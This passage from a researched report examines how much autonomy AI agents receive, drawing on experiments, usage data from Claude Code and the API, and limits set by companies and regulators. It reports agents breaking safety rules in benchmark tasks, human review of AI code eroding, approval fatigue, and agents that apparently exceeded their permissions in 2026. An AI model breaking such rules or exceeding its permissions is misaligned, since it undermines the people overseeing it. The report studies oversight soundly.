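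The whole gain came from computation about an imaginary board. The comparison understates what search contributed, because the network had learned from games played with search. Google DeepMind (2017) explains that the program started with no knowledge of Go and played against itself using both the network and search. According to the same source, training adjusted the network to predict the moves and winners of those games.

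AlphaGo Zero shows that internal search can add a great deal of ability in tool mode, but the gain will be smaller in fields that nobody can simulate well. Go suits search because a program can simulate the consequences of any move perfectly. A program that plans a product launch has to rely on a rough model of customers and rivals, so looking further ahead may only compound its errors.

### Tools on and off

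Language models also improve when they can use software tools. According to OpenAI's own figures from April 2025, its o4-mini model solved 92.7 per cent of the problems in a competition for American school students without tools and 99.5 per cent when it could run Python code. Its larger o3 model scored 20.3 per cent without tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by specialists, and 24.9 per cent when it could run code and browse the web. Running a calculation and reading a web page have little effect on the outside world, so a system can have both tools and still leave every decision to a person.

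Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, tested GPT-5 on 300 tasks in a medical records system, such as checking a patient's records or ordering a drug. In one version, the model wrote its own requests to the system. In another, it could use only eight fixed tools, one for each kind of request the tasks needed. It completed 64 per cent of the tasks with free access and 59 per cent with the fixed tools. But it broke at least one safety rule in 39 per cent of tasks with free access, compared with 23 per cent with the fixed tools. A hospital would probably not accept so many more violations in return for a slightly higher completion rate, especially as the next version of the system made up the difference in completed tasks.

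### Limits enforced in code

In that version, ordinary software checked each action before it took effect. Developers usually write an agent's rules into its instructions and trust the model to follow them. Hong and colleagues kept those instructions but also turned as many rules as they could into code. When an airline's agent tries to cancel a ticket, for example, the code checks that the ticket belongs to the customer who is asking. If it doesn't, the code blocks the cancellation and returns a message naming the broken rule. The code can also require the user's confirmation before a risky action, so the approval step doesn't depend on the model's judgment.

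The researchers ran the same models on airline bookings, an in-car assistant and medical records, with and without these checks. The table compares the results, which for medical records come from the runs with the eight fixed tools.

| Test and model | Runs breaking a rule, no checks | Task success, no checks | Task success, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
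| In-car assistant, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

Task success did not fall in any of the tests. The gains for the in-car assistant and medical records were statistically significant, while those for the airline, which had only 50 tasks, could be due to chance. After reading the agents' logs, Hong and colleagues suggest that the error messages helped. An agent without checks could finish with a forbidden action and fail the task, whereas a blocked agent was told what was wrong and tried something else.

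With the checks on, no run broke any of the rules in the code, but the checks guaranteed this by design. Hong and colleagues report that code could enforce 74 per cent of the 126 relevant rules in the three tests, nearly all of them with simple checks. Code could not enforce rules about tone, made-up information or common sense, such as a ban on offering compensation unless the customer "explicitly" asks for it. A language model wrote the medical rules and played the users, so real hospitals and customers may be harder to handle.

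The method works best for narrow systems. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 safety tests for agents and found only five with checkable rules that applied across all of an agent's tasks, all for agents confined to one field. An engineer can list what an airline agent must never do, but making such a list for a general coding agent is much harder. This partly supports the stability claim in narrow fields, since a company has less reason to remove a limit that doesn't reduce success. But the simulated users confirm actions immediately, so the tests did not measure how long an agent would wait for a busy person.

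### Predicting and acting

Freedom to act can also affect a system through its training. Companies usually turn a base model, which only predicts text, into a chatbot by rewarding it for answers that people prefer. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Li, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting vs. Acting*, tested whether RLHF makes models worse at predicting text. They compared Llama 2 and OLMo, two openly available base models, with versions trained with RLHF.

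They measured prediction by perplexity,

exp(−(1/*N*) Σ log *p*(*xᵢ* | *x*₁, …, *xᵢ*₋₁)),

where *p* is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next, and *N* is the number of pieces. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among ten equally likely continuations. The RLHF versions had higher perplexity than their base models on all kinds of text, including the helpful conversations that RLHF is meant to encourage. Li and colleagues then trained both kinds of model further on each collection of text, and the RLHF versions still did not catch up.

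The RLHF versions were much better at predicting their own writing. On text they had produced, they gave their top choice an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with less than 0.7 for the base models. They also repeated themselves when asked the same question many times. Across 80 questions with 100 answers each, the most common run of ten word-pieces appeared in an average of 60 per cent of a model's answers to a question.

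Li and colleagues think these repeated phrases serve as an outline. To write a long, coherent answer, a model has to predict roughly what it will write later, so it steers towards text it can predict. A pure predictor instead has to keep some probability on everything a person might write. They argue that a model of limited size must therefore trade one ability against the other. They suggest combining two models, one that predicts and one that acts, which resembles the division in Bengio's Scientist AI.

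This theory goes further than the experiments. The RLHF models answered questions but did not act on the world, and Li and colleagues tested only a few models. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) offers a simpler explanation for part of the effect: people prefer to read answers that differ from the ones they would write. Training on human preferences can then make a model less human-like even if people wrote all the training text and the model does no planning.

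Most later studies found similar losses when they used models to predict people, though they did not repeat the perplexity tests. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 pairs of base and aligned models on more than 10,000 human decisions. In bargaining and other games with several rounds, the base model predicted better nearly ten times as often as the aligned one. The result reversed in one-round games, probably because people's choices there are closer to textbook recommendations. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) also found a loss after several kinds of post-training. The average effect was small, at 0.14 standard deviations or less, but it grew with each generation of Alibaba's Qwen models.

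These results are evidence against the idea that, to predict well, a system must be trained to pursue rewards. A plain predictor may even be the better choice for forecasting how a negotiation will go. But RLHF models follow instructions far better, and *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) notes that they also do better on common benchmarks. A base model would be of little use to a doctor who wants a clear answer, because it might continue the question with another question.

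### People and AI together

Tool mode assumes that a person adds something by making the final decision. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone tested this assumption in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments with 370 results. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together, so the researchers could compare each team with the better of the two working alone.

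On average, the teams performed about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than their better member (effect size −0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The loss came from tasks in which people chose among options, such as diagnosing a disease, where the effect was −0.27. In tasks that involved creating something, such as writing a text, the effect was +0.19, but this gain could be due to chance, and only about a tenth of the results came from such tasks. The difference between the two kinds of task was significant.

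Two of the experiments show how this happens. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake with 55 per cent accuracy and the AI with 73 per cent. Together they reached 69 per cent, because people sometimes overruled the AI when it was correct. In the other, people identified birds with 81 per cent accuracy and the AI with 73 per cent, but together they reached 90 per cent. People who were good at the task could apparently also tell when to trust the AI. Across the whole analysis, teams gained when people were better than the AI and lost when the AI was better.

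An approval step can therefore reduce accuracy as well as speed, and this becomes more likely as AI improves. But people working with AI did much better than people alone, so a hospital that will not let AI decide by itself still gains from using it as an adviser. The experiments measured average performance, so they are weak evidence about the rare, serious errors that can justify a review.

The studies in the meta-analysis appeared between 2020 and mid-2023, before most current language models. The 2025 hurricane forecasts fit the same pattern, although they were not an experiment. Specialists who could consult DeepMind's model did worse than the model on three-day forecasts of Atlantic storm tracks, where it was strong, and better on Pacific wind speeds, where it was weak. The MASAI mammography trial can't test the pattern because it had no group whose mammograms were read by AI alone.

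### Review as a bottleneck

Programmers usually submit their work as pull requests, proposed changes that a colleague reviews before merging them into the product. In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

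Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. To estimate how much of this came from AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they began using it, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose use had not changed. They estimated that AI use at its April 2026 level increased output 1.46-fold. The direction of this effect is more certain than its size, because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. Two other methods gave average gains of only about 14 and 18 per cent, neither significant at the usual level, though the researchers argue that these methods understate a gain that grows with use.

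The company's pull requests rose 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The company responded by automating much of the review.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an AI program | about 19% | about 84% |
| Received a written comment from a person | about 39% | about 21% |
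| Merged | 91% | 85% |

By a rough calculation, people reviewed more than twice as many pull requests as before, but the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. Reviewers also approved more pull requests without writing a comment. After adjusting for size, pull requests labelled as AI-written still took about 20 per cent longer to go from first human review to merging than others by the same author in the same month. Late in the study, the company began letting software approve some changes on its own. This is the pressure Gwern described, although the company weakened its approval step gradually and never abolished it.

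Quality did not obviously fall when humans reviewed less. The merge rate fell only slightly, and the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change did not rise. But a high merge rate is poor evidence of quality when reviewers have become more lenient, and developers undo only the mistakes they notice. Neither measure would reveal a security hole that nobody has found or code that will be hard to maintain in three years. He and colleagues therefore rule out a sudden collapse in quality but not a slow decline. They also call the company an unusually favourable case, since it did not limit spending on AI tools and had many new projects.

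Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. Across the 224 AI-developing organisations in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), people typically reviewed a smaller share of AI-written pull requests than of others, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when each contributor was weighted equally, which suggests it came from a few very active users. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), agent-written pull requests merged faster on average than human ones, even though those from four of the five agents drew more comments. The slower reviews at He's company may therefore reflect its heavy workload or harder changes, and other teams may not have the same problem.

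### Research without a supervisor

A pull request is small enough for a colleague to judge in minutes or hours. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents much more freedom. They took the central questions of two AI papers and asked an agent to write a paper answering each. One question was about controlling the personas that language models adopt. The other was about detecting when the data in a table no longer resemble the data a model learned from. The original papers were unpublished, so the agents could not look up the answers.

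The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, including a one-day extension, $3,000 for its own use of the model, additional computing power for experiments, and open web access. They read the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished papers. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the scaffold, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. The engineering went much better than most colleagues had predicted. Of the 11 who answered a question about it beforehand, nine had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not resolve.

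The original authors then reviewed both papers as they would for a leading conference and rejected them, scoring one 2 and the other 1 on a scale of 1 to 6. The agents had begun with sensible ideas, similar to the authors' own first attempts, but dropped them after small and weak tests. After several signals for detecting changed data failed, one agent concluded that no working signal existed, which Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called "a huge leap".

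The agents also made poor use of good criticism. Other AI programs reviewed their drafts and found many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but never started again with a new approach. Both agents finished with more than half of their budget for the model unspent.

Extended reasoning helped, but not enough. In pilot runs without it, the same model wrote papers so much worse that the researchers didn't send them to the original authors. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different scaffold had most of the same problems, except that it spent its budget too quickly. Kirgis and colleagues tentatively conclude that more time or money would have changed little.

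Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the submissions. The core team, which includes Kapoor and Narayanan, discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. The team published the reviews and much of the other material so that others could check its judgment, and it plans to repeat the test with newer models.

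The experiment had no group in which a researcher guided the agent, so it can't show how much supervision would have helped. It might have helped early on. According to the records, both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours, and a supervisor who looked at the results then could have told them to run a stronger test. An approval step at that point would have taken perhaps an hour of a six-day project. By Gwern's own formula, that delay would hardly have slowed the work, but a person who had to approve each of the hundreds of experiments could easily have become the bottleneck.

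## Usage records and surveys on how much autonomy people grant

Experiments can measure the drawbacks of an approval step, but only usage records can show whether people keep the step once they are free to drop it. The most detailed records come from Anthropic, which makes Claude and sells the agents it studies. It has data that no outsider can get, but it also benefits if customers decide that agents should have more freedom. Most of its data on agents concern programming, where people can test a result before they rely on it.

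### How long Claude Code works alone

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) draws on two sources. The first is Claude Code, a coding agent that edits a programmer's files and runs commands. Because Anthropic runs this product, its researchers could follow whole sessions. The second is Anthropic's API, through which other businesses build Claude into their own software. There the researchers saw only individual tool calls, such as one command or one message, and could not link them into sessions. For privacy reasons, they did not read the underlying transcripts. Claude classified the transcripts, and the researchers checked its labels against internal data where they could.

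In Claude Code, a turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, it asks a question, or the user interrupts it. The median turn took about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

The rise was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out. Anthropic concludes that better models were not the only cause, and that existing models could handle more autonomy than people gave them. It also cites an estimate by METR, which tests AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete about half of tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic accepts that this estimate is not directly comparable with turn length. METR's figure is the time a person would need, while a turn's length is the time Claude spends.

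After mid-January, the longest turns became somewhat shorter. Anthropic suggests this was partly because the number of users doubled by mid-February and partly because people returned from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work. A change in users and projects could also have lengthened the longest turns in the autumn, so the earlier rise is weak evidence that individual users were becoming more trusting.

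Anthropic's own staff provide better evidence. Between August and December 2025, the average number of times they intervened per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. It is reasonable to intervene less as results improve. But Claude judged which tasks were hard and which attempts succeeded, and few customers know the product as well as Anthropic's staff do, so customers may behave differently.

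### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

By default, Claude Code asks for permission before it runs a command or changes a file, but users can turn on full auto-approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, and people with about 750 used it in over 40 per cent. Some of the more experienced users may have wanted auto-approval from the start and taken a while to change the setting.

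Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people with around 10 sessions. Anthropic thinks that experienced users have moved from approving each action in advance to watching the work and stepping in when it goes wrong. However, The Decoder wrote that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

The reasons for the interruptions support some of that scepticism. In about 32 per cent of them, the user corrected Claude or supplied missing technical context. Another 17 per cent came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 per cent the user already had enough help to go on alone. If these shares are the same at every level of experience, new users interrupted to correct or inform Claude in about 1.6 per cent of turns and experienced users in about 2.9 per cent. These figures leave out corrections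 that users made in their next message, after Claude had stopped.

On the most complex tasks, Claude stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35 per cent of stops), and only 11 per cent of stops were requests for approval. These questions bring a person back into the work, but they depend on the model detecting its own uncertainty, which checks in the scaffold, like those Hong and colleagues tested, do not require.

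### Who makes the decisions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines who makes the decisions in coding sessions, which time and clicks reveal little about. It uses about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to Claude or the user. On average, users made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what would count as finished, but only 20 per cent of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run.

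Each prompt in Claude Code led to about ten actions on average. Claude took about eight actions per turn when users made most of the execution decisions, and about 16 when it made most of the planning decisions itself. A typical user therefore sets the goal and lets Claude choose the method. This is well short of open-ended agency, although an agent that chooses its own commands can still do damage while pursuing a goal someone else set.

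Claude typically took about five actions per prompt from users who seemed to be novices at the task, and about 12 per prompt from those who seemed to be experts. A classifier labelled a success as verified if there was hard evidence for it, such as passing tests or saved code that matched the request. By this standard, 15 per cent of novice sessions succeeded, compared with 28 to 33 per cent of sessions by users at intermediate level or above.

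If the people best able to judge the work delegate the most, their trust is probably justified. But the ratings are partly circular, because Claude judged both expertise and success from the same transcripts. One sign of expertise was that the user corrected Claude more than Claude corrected the user, so Claude could rate someone as a novice because the session went badly. The study also leaves out non-interactive use, in which nobody exchanges messages with Claude as it works. Anthropic describes this as a substantial share of activity, and it is probably where people supervise least.

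### Whole tasks or step by step

Anthropic's Economic Index, published since early 2025, gives a longer view and covers more than programming. It sorts conversations with Claude into "automation" and "augmentation", terms defined in its September 2025 edition. In automation, the user hands over a task and at most sends feedback on the result. The purest form is the "directive" conversation, in which Claude completes the task with very little back-and-forth. In augmentation, the user learns something, works with Claude on a task or asks it to check their work.

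The table gives the shares for Claude's chat product, from the September edition and Anthropic's January 2026 edition.

| Chat conversations | January 2025 | August 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive | 27% | 39% | 32% |
| All automation | 41% | 49% | 45% |
| All augmentation | 56% | 47% | 52% |

In August 2025, automation overtook augmentation for the first time, and Anthropic wrote that users were giving Claude more autonomy. Three months later, half of the increase in automation had reversed. Anthropic suggested that new features, such as memory across conversations, had encouraged people to work more closely with Claude. In February 2026, augmentation was at 53 per cent, according to PPC Land.

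Some of this movement may come from the measurement, because between two editions Anthropic changed the model that classifies the conversations. When it ran the older model on the August data, the automation share was 45 per cent instead of 49, a difference as large as the later fall. The safest reading is that chat users split about evenly between handing tasks over and working step by step, with somewhat more handing over than at the start of 2025.

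By contrast, 77 per cent of business use through the API was automation in August 2025, as expected when a company's software sends the requests and nobody is there to reply. Automation still dominated in November. Anthropic's March 2026 edition reports that automation's share fell sharply in February, but businesses had not necessarily taken decisions back from Claude. Claude Code had come to make up a large share of the API sample, and it splits each job into small calls that the classifier labels as separate tasks. PPC Land attributes the fall to this kind of change in classification. Between November and February, automated sales outreach and automated trading at least doubled their shares of API use.

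The index's "automation" category also includes tool-like use. A request to translate a document counts as automation, although Claude only returns a translation and the user decides what to do with it. A conversation with a dozen rounds of revision counts as augmentation, even if Claude changes files on the user's computer during it. The chat figures therefore measure how much of the thinking people hand over, not how much they let Claude do without approval.

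In chat, experienced users delegated less, the opposite of the pattern in Claude Code. People who had signed up at least six months earlier gave fewer directive instructions, worked through more tasks step by step and succeeded more often. Anthropic admits that this contradicts its earlier guess that experienced users would automate more. Early adopters may differ from later ones, and those who got poor results have probably left. Still, the finding is evidence against a general rule that people delegate more as they get used to AI.

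Anthropic's June 2026 edition suggests that the product matters more. It rates, from 1 to 5, how much Claude decides for itself in each conversation. For 26 of 31 kinds of output, the rating was higher in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork, an Anthropic product for office work. About two-thirds of the average gap of 0.37 points came from people delegating more on the same tasks. For blog posts, for example, the median chat or Cowork conversation took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session had one human prompt.

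Claude Code users choose the strongest models more often, but that does not explain the difference, because Claude Code was still 0.26 points higher among conversations that used the mid-sized Sonnet models. This supports Feng and colleagues' view that autonomy is a design decision. It also bears on the stability claim, because a company can raise the autonomy people grant by moving them to another product, without improving the model or persuading anyone to trust it more. Some of the gap may come from the users, since people who want to delegate are more likely to open Claude Code.

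The same edition links usage records to survey answers from about 9,700 Claude users. People who delegated whole tasks more often were more optimistic about their pay and job security, and were as likely as others to report that they were learning more. Anthropic notes that skills can erode even when people report learning, so the survey doesn't rule out the kind of deskilling that the Polish colonoscopy study suggested. The respondents were regular Claude users who chose to answer, and only 12 per cent were women.

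### Agents in other companies

The February study also scored 998,481 tool calls from the API. About 80 per cent came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73 per cent seemed to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8 per cent of the actions looked irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. These figures are good evidence that granting autonomy differs from losing control, since an agent can act alone within narrow permissions and people can undo most of what it does.

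These percentages are less reassuring in absolute terms, because 0.8 per cent of the sample is about 8,000 irreversible actions. Anthropic also found that Claude sometimes labelled a call as having human involvement when it had none, but rarely the reverse, so 73 per cent is an upper limit on the involvement visible in the data. Some companies may review the work later, where Anthropic can't see it. Some calls, including many of the riskiest, were probably security tests that affected nothing real.

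People took part in 87 per cent of calls for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67 per cent of calls for complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Approving every step is less practical when a task has hundreds of them. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of all the calls, and no other field for more than a few per cent. Sampling single calls exaggerates software's share, because a coding job may need hundreds of calls and a restaurant booking only a few. Because so many of the calls come from coding, the averages describe programmers better than they describe banks or hospitals.

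*The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Leon Staufer and colleagues, documented 30 agents from many developers, using public information and correspondence with the companies, and graded them on the five levels of autonomy that Feng and colleagues had proposed. Chat assistants were mostly at the lower levels. Browser agents, which click through websites for their users, were at the top two and gave people few chances to step in during a task. Developers had published safety evaluations of agentic behaviour for only four of the 13 agents with the most autonomy. Companies may have tested the other nine privately, but customers cannot use unpublished results to judge how much autonomy to give those agents.

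For a survey of businesses, the consulting firm McKinsey questioned 1,719 people in 97 countries in May and June 2026, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*. TechRadar's *Well it's about time* reports that 40 per cent of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. Among smaller firms, the share was 22 per cent and had barely changed.

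Even among the large firms, most that are scaling agents probably use them in only a few departments. Across the two groups combined, about 28 per cent of respondents' firms were scaling agents somewhere, but the share in any single business function ranged from 3 per cent in manufacturing to 12 per cent in IT.

Financial returns have been slower to appear. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), eight in ten respondents say AI has made them more productive, but TechRadar quotes McKinsey as saying that firms' confidence in AI is growing faster than the immediate returns they can attribute to it. Firms may be investing ahead of the results, or following their competitors, as Gwern would expect. The survey relies on what managers report, and McKinsey earns money by advising companies on AI. It also counts a firm as scaling agents whether the agents act freely or wait for permission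 at every step, so it measures how widely firms use agents but not how much autonomy they grant them.

### Earned trust or inattention

Users of Claude Code accept 93 per cent of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic blames approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention after clicking "approve" many times. It responded with a mode in which software makes most of these decisions and blocks actions it classifies as dangerous.

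A high approval rate does not prove that users are approving requests because they are tired of reviewing them, since most requests may deserve approval. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 30 of them harmful, and two users each approve 930. The first user reads the requests and refuses 27 of the harmful ones, along with 43 that were safe but not what she wanted. The second refuses 70 at random. Both have an approval rate of 93 per cent, but the first user lets through three harmful requests and the second about 28.

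Measuring the share of harmful requests that users refuse would distinguish skill from inattention. To know which requests were harmful, a company could plant fake ones that look dangerous but do nothing. If experienced users caught as many of these as beginners did, while approving ordinary requests faster, they would have learned what to look for, whereas catching fewer would mean they had stopped looking. For users who have switched approvals off, the company could instead measure how often they notice a planted mistake while the agent is working or before they use the result.

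Well-founded trust should also vary with the stakes. A programmer using judgment might let an agent edit test files but check every command that touches the customer database, rather than approve both without reading. Trust should fall after a serious mistake, or when a new model replaces a familiar one, and recover only with good results. The steady rise in auto-approval could mean either that users have learned Claude is reliable or that they are tired of clicking. Anthropic's February study measured how often people interrupted, but not how many mistakes they let pass.

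People who trust an AI system can also stop paying attention to it without meaning to. In Inc. Russia, a professor at Drexel University warns that a system may work reliably for months, so staff learn that checking rarely changes the result. When it fails, their employer still expects them to step in and take responsibility. This would make a very reliable agent harder to supervise than a mediocre one.

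Agents can also produce more than people can realistically check. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, the agents working interactively with the company's staff were working six times as many hours as the staff. Reading everything their agents wrote would have taken even non-technical employees half of their working week. They have to choose what to read, so the quality of their oversight depends on whether they choose the parts most likely to be wrong.

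These employees still kept some control over their agents. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* adds that agents spent about 80 per cent of their session time waiting for a person, and that the share of interactive sessions devoted to setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10 to 22 per cent between autumn 2025 and spring 2026. Some agents may have been waiting for people who had moved on to other work, but long waits would also be expected if people still make the important decisions. Such waits give a company a reason to remove approval steps, as the software firm that He and colleagues studied had begun to do.

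Anthropic argues that regulators should not require a person to approve every action, because this would slow people down without necessarily making anyone safer. The 93 per cent figure gives this argument some support, since requiring approval protects nobody if people approve automatically. Anthropic also sells agents, so the argument serves its commercial interests. The argument is strongest for software, where users can run the code and see whether it works. Anthropic itself points out that checking an agent's output in law, medicine or finance can take considerable effort. A lawyer who lets an agent draft a contract may not discover a bad clause until the other side relies on it, so years of use without apparent problems would be much weaker evidence than in software that the agent deserved her trust.

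## Case histories of limits set by companies and regulators

Users choose how much freedom to give an AI system, but only within limits set by developers such as OpenAI and regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The important facts about each limit are what it was, who set it, what pressure it came under, and whether it was kept, changed or dropped.

### ChatGPT's move from answers to actions

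When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the program could only reply in text. It had no access to anything beyond its training data, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI debuts new plugin feature for ChatGPT* (2023). This was tool mode, because a person had to send any email ChatGPT drafted. OpenAI had set this limit itself, so it could remove the limit without asking anyone.

OpenAI began to loosen the limit on ChatGPT's use of outside tools four months after launching it. *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) announced add-ons that let the model fetch current information, run calculations and use other companies' services. OpenAI was responding to demand, writing that users had been asking for plugins since the launch and that many developers were already experimenting. Because of safety concerns, it released the plugins gradually so that it could study them in real use.

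By early 2025, OpenAI had two products, deep research and Operator. Deep research searched the web through a text-only browser and compiled long reports, as VentureBeat's *OpenAI unveils ChatGPT agent that gives ChatGPT its own computer* explains. It took many steps by itself, but a person then read the report and decided what to do. Operator carried out tasks on websites through a browser it could see and click in.

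OpenAI combined the two in July 2025 as ChatGPT agent. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), it could also run code in a terminal with limited network access and connect to a user's files, such as those on Google Drive. *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) includes a sample request to analyse three competitors and make a slide deck, which leaves the decisions to whoever reads the slides. Another sample request, to plan a Japanese breakfast for four and buy the ingredients, has the agent spend the user's money.

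OpenAI presented this as a way to combine research with action, so that ChatGPT could finish jobs it had previously only helped with. According to VentureBeat, The Information had reported days earlier that OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to compete more directly with Microsoft's Office programs. Competition probably played a part, but a press report about a company's plans is weak evidence of why it launched a particular product.

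Some limits remained. The agent asked users to log in to websites themselves, and the system card says that OpenAI built on the controls it had developed for Operator. In its release notes, *ChatGPT agent* (2025), OpenAI promised that the agent would fill in forms and edit spreadsheets while "keeping you in control". OpenAI had replaced a limit on what the product could do with limits on how it did it, so customers who want to use ChatGPT only for asking questions now have to choose to do so.

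In 2026, the company paused some training and use of its agents in response to several of them exceeding their permissions. Until then, each step since 2022 had given ChatGPT more ways to act.

### Devices with one permitted use

In the United States, a company needs permission before it can sell a medical device, and the FDA authorises each device for a stated intended use. IDx-DR, an eye test that works without a doctor, is authorised to detect diabetic retinopathy. Its maker would have to go back to the agency before selling the same software as a glaucoma test. A company would generally have to do the same before letting its advisory software make the decision itself.

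Most makers of AI medical devices use an FDA route called 510(k), in which they show that their device is equivalent to an existing one. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* explains that they must take a stricter route, either De Novo or premarket approval, if nothing equivalent is on the market. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* counts 1,614 authorisations of AI devices between 1995 and June 2026. Of these, 1,553 went through 510(k), 40 through De Novo and 21 through premarket approval.

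The equivalence rule slows the shift from software that advises a doctor to software that decides alone, but doesn't prevent it permanently. The first product to decide alone has no earlier device to be compared with, as was the case for IDx-DR in 2018. Once the FDA had authorised IDx-DR, makers of later eye tests could compare their products with it. A single well-tested exception can therefore make later ones easier to approve.

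Devices that decide without a clinician still seem to be rare, and the best-documented ones are the diabetic eye tests. Official lists are a poor guide to the exact number. *Mapping the AI-Enabled Medical Device Landscape in Australia and the United States* sorts 1,357 devices on the FDA's list by function and finds that 780 interpret images or signals, 380 support decisions or make predictions, and 104 help to plan or deliver treatment. But the first category would include both programs that mark scans for a radiologist and programs that, like IDx-DR, give the result themselves.

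IDx-DR is also the clearest case of a product that has stayed narrow. The same photographs can show signs of glaucoma and macular degeneration, so its maker has an obvious reason to add more diseases. Yet the newer version tested in American clinics used a different camera and still looked only for diabetic retinopathy. This history is good evidence that a limit on a system's field can last. It is no evidence about limits on a system's freedom to act, because the device never needed a person to approve its results.

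Narrow devices also need customers who will pay for them. In July 2026 the agency that runs Medicare, the American health insurance programme mainly for older people, proposed a separate payment category for software that performs a clinical service. According to the law firm Holland & Knight's briefing *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), 21 billing codes would move to a new payment track in 2027, including those for AI that reads retinal images for diabetic retinopathy. This would help makers earn money from software that does a single task. The firm also warns that payment per use could increase spending without a clear benefit to patients, because each extra use costs the maker almost nothing.

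### Software that only advises

Some medical software needs no authorisation because the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 took certain kinds of decision-support software out of the legal definition of a device, according to FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). A program must meet four criteria to qualify. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) quotes the last two, which require that the program support or give recommendations to a health professional, and that the professional be able to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so as not to rely primarily on the software.

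The fourth criterion is close to a legal definition of tool mode, and it includes Armstrong's condition that the person can judge what the system proposes. It also gives companies a reason to build tools, because a program that meets all four criteria can be sold without the FDA's approval. Aguirre proposed a similar incentive for general-purpose models that would exempt passive systems from the strictest rules.

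A case from Utah shows what such advice can achieve. In FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, Jim Hotaling, a surgeon and the chief innovation officer of University of Utah Health, described a tool that searched a young patient's long medical record. It flagged that three male relatives had died of sudden cardiac death before age 40. Hotaling could easily check this by asking the patient, who confirmed it and then received treatment for a dangerous heart rhythm. This is a single success chosen by a hospital executive, so it is weak evidence of how often the tool is right.

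In January 2026 the FDA loosened its reading of the third criterion. Under its 2022 guidance, a program that gave a single recommendation usually failed, because the agency expected a list of options. The FDA now intends not to enforce its rules against such a program if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the program meets the other criteria. Arnold & Porter points out that the FDA doesn't define the phrase. According to the National Law Review, the agency also no longer fails a program on the third criterion because it is used for urgent decisions.

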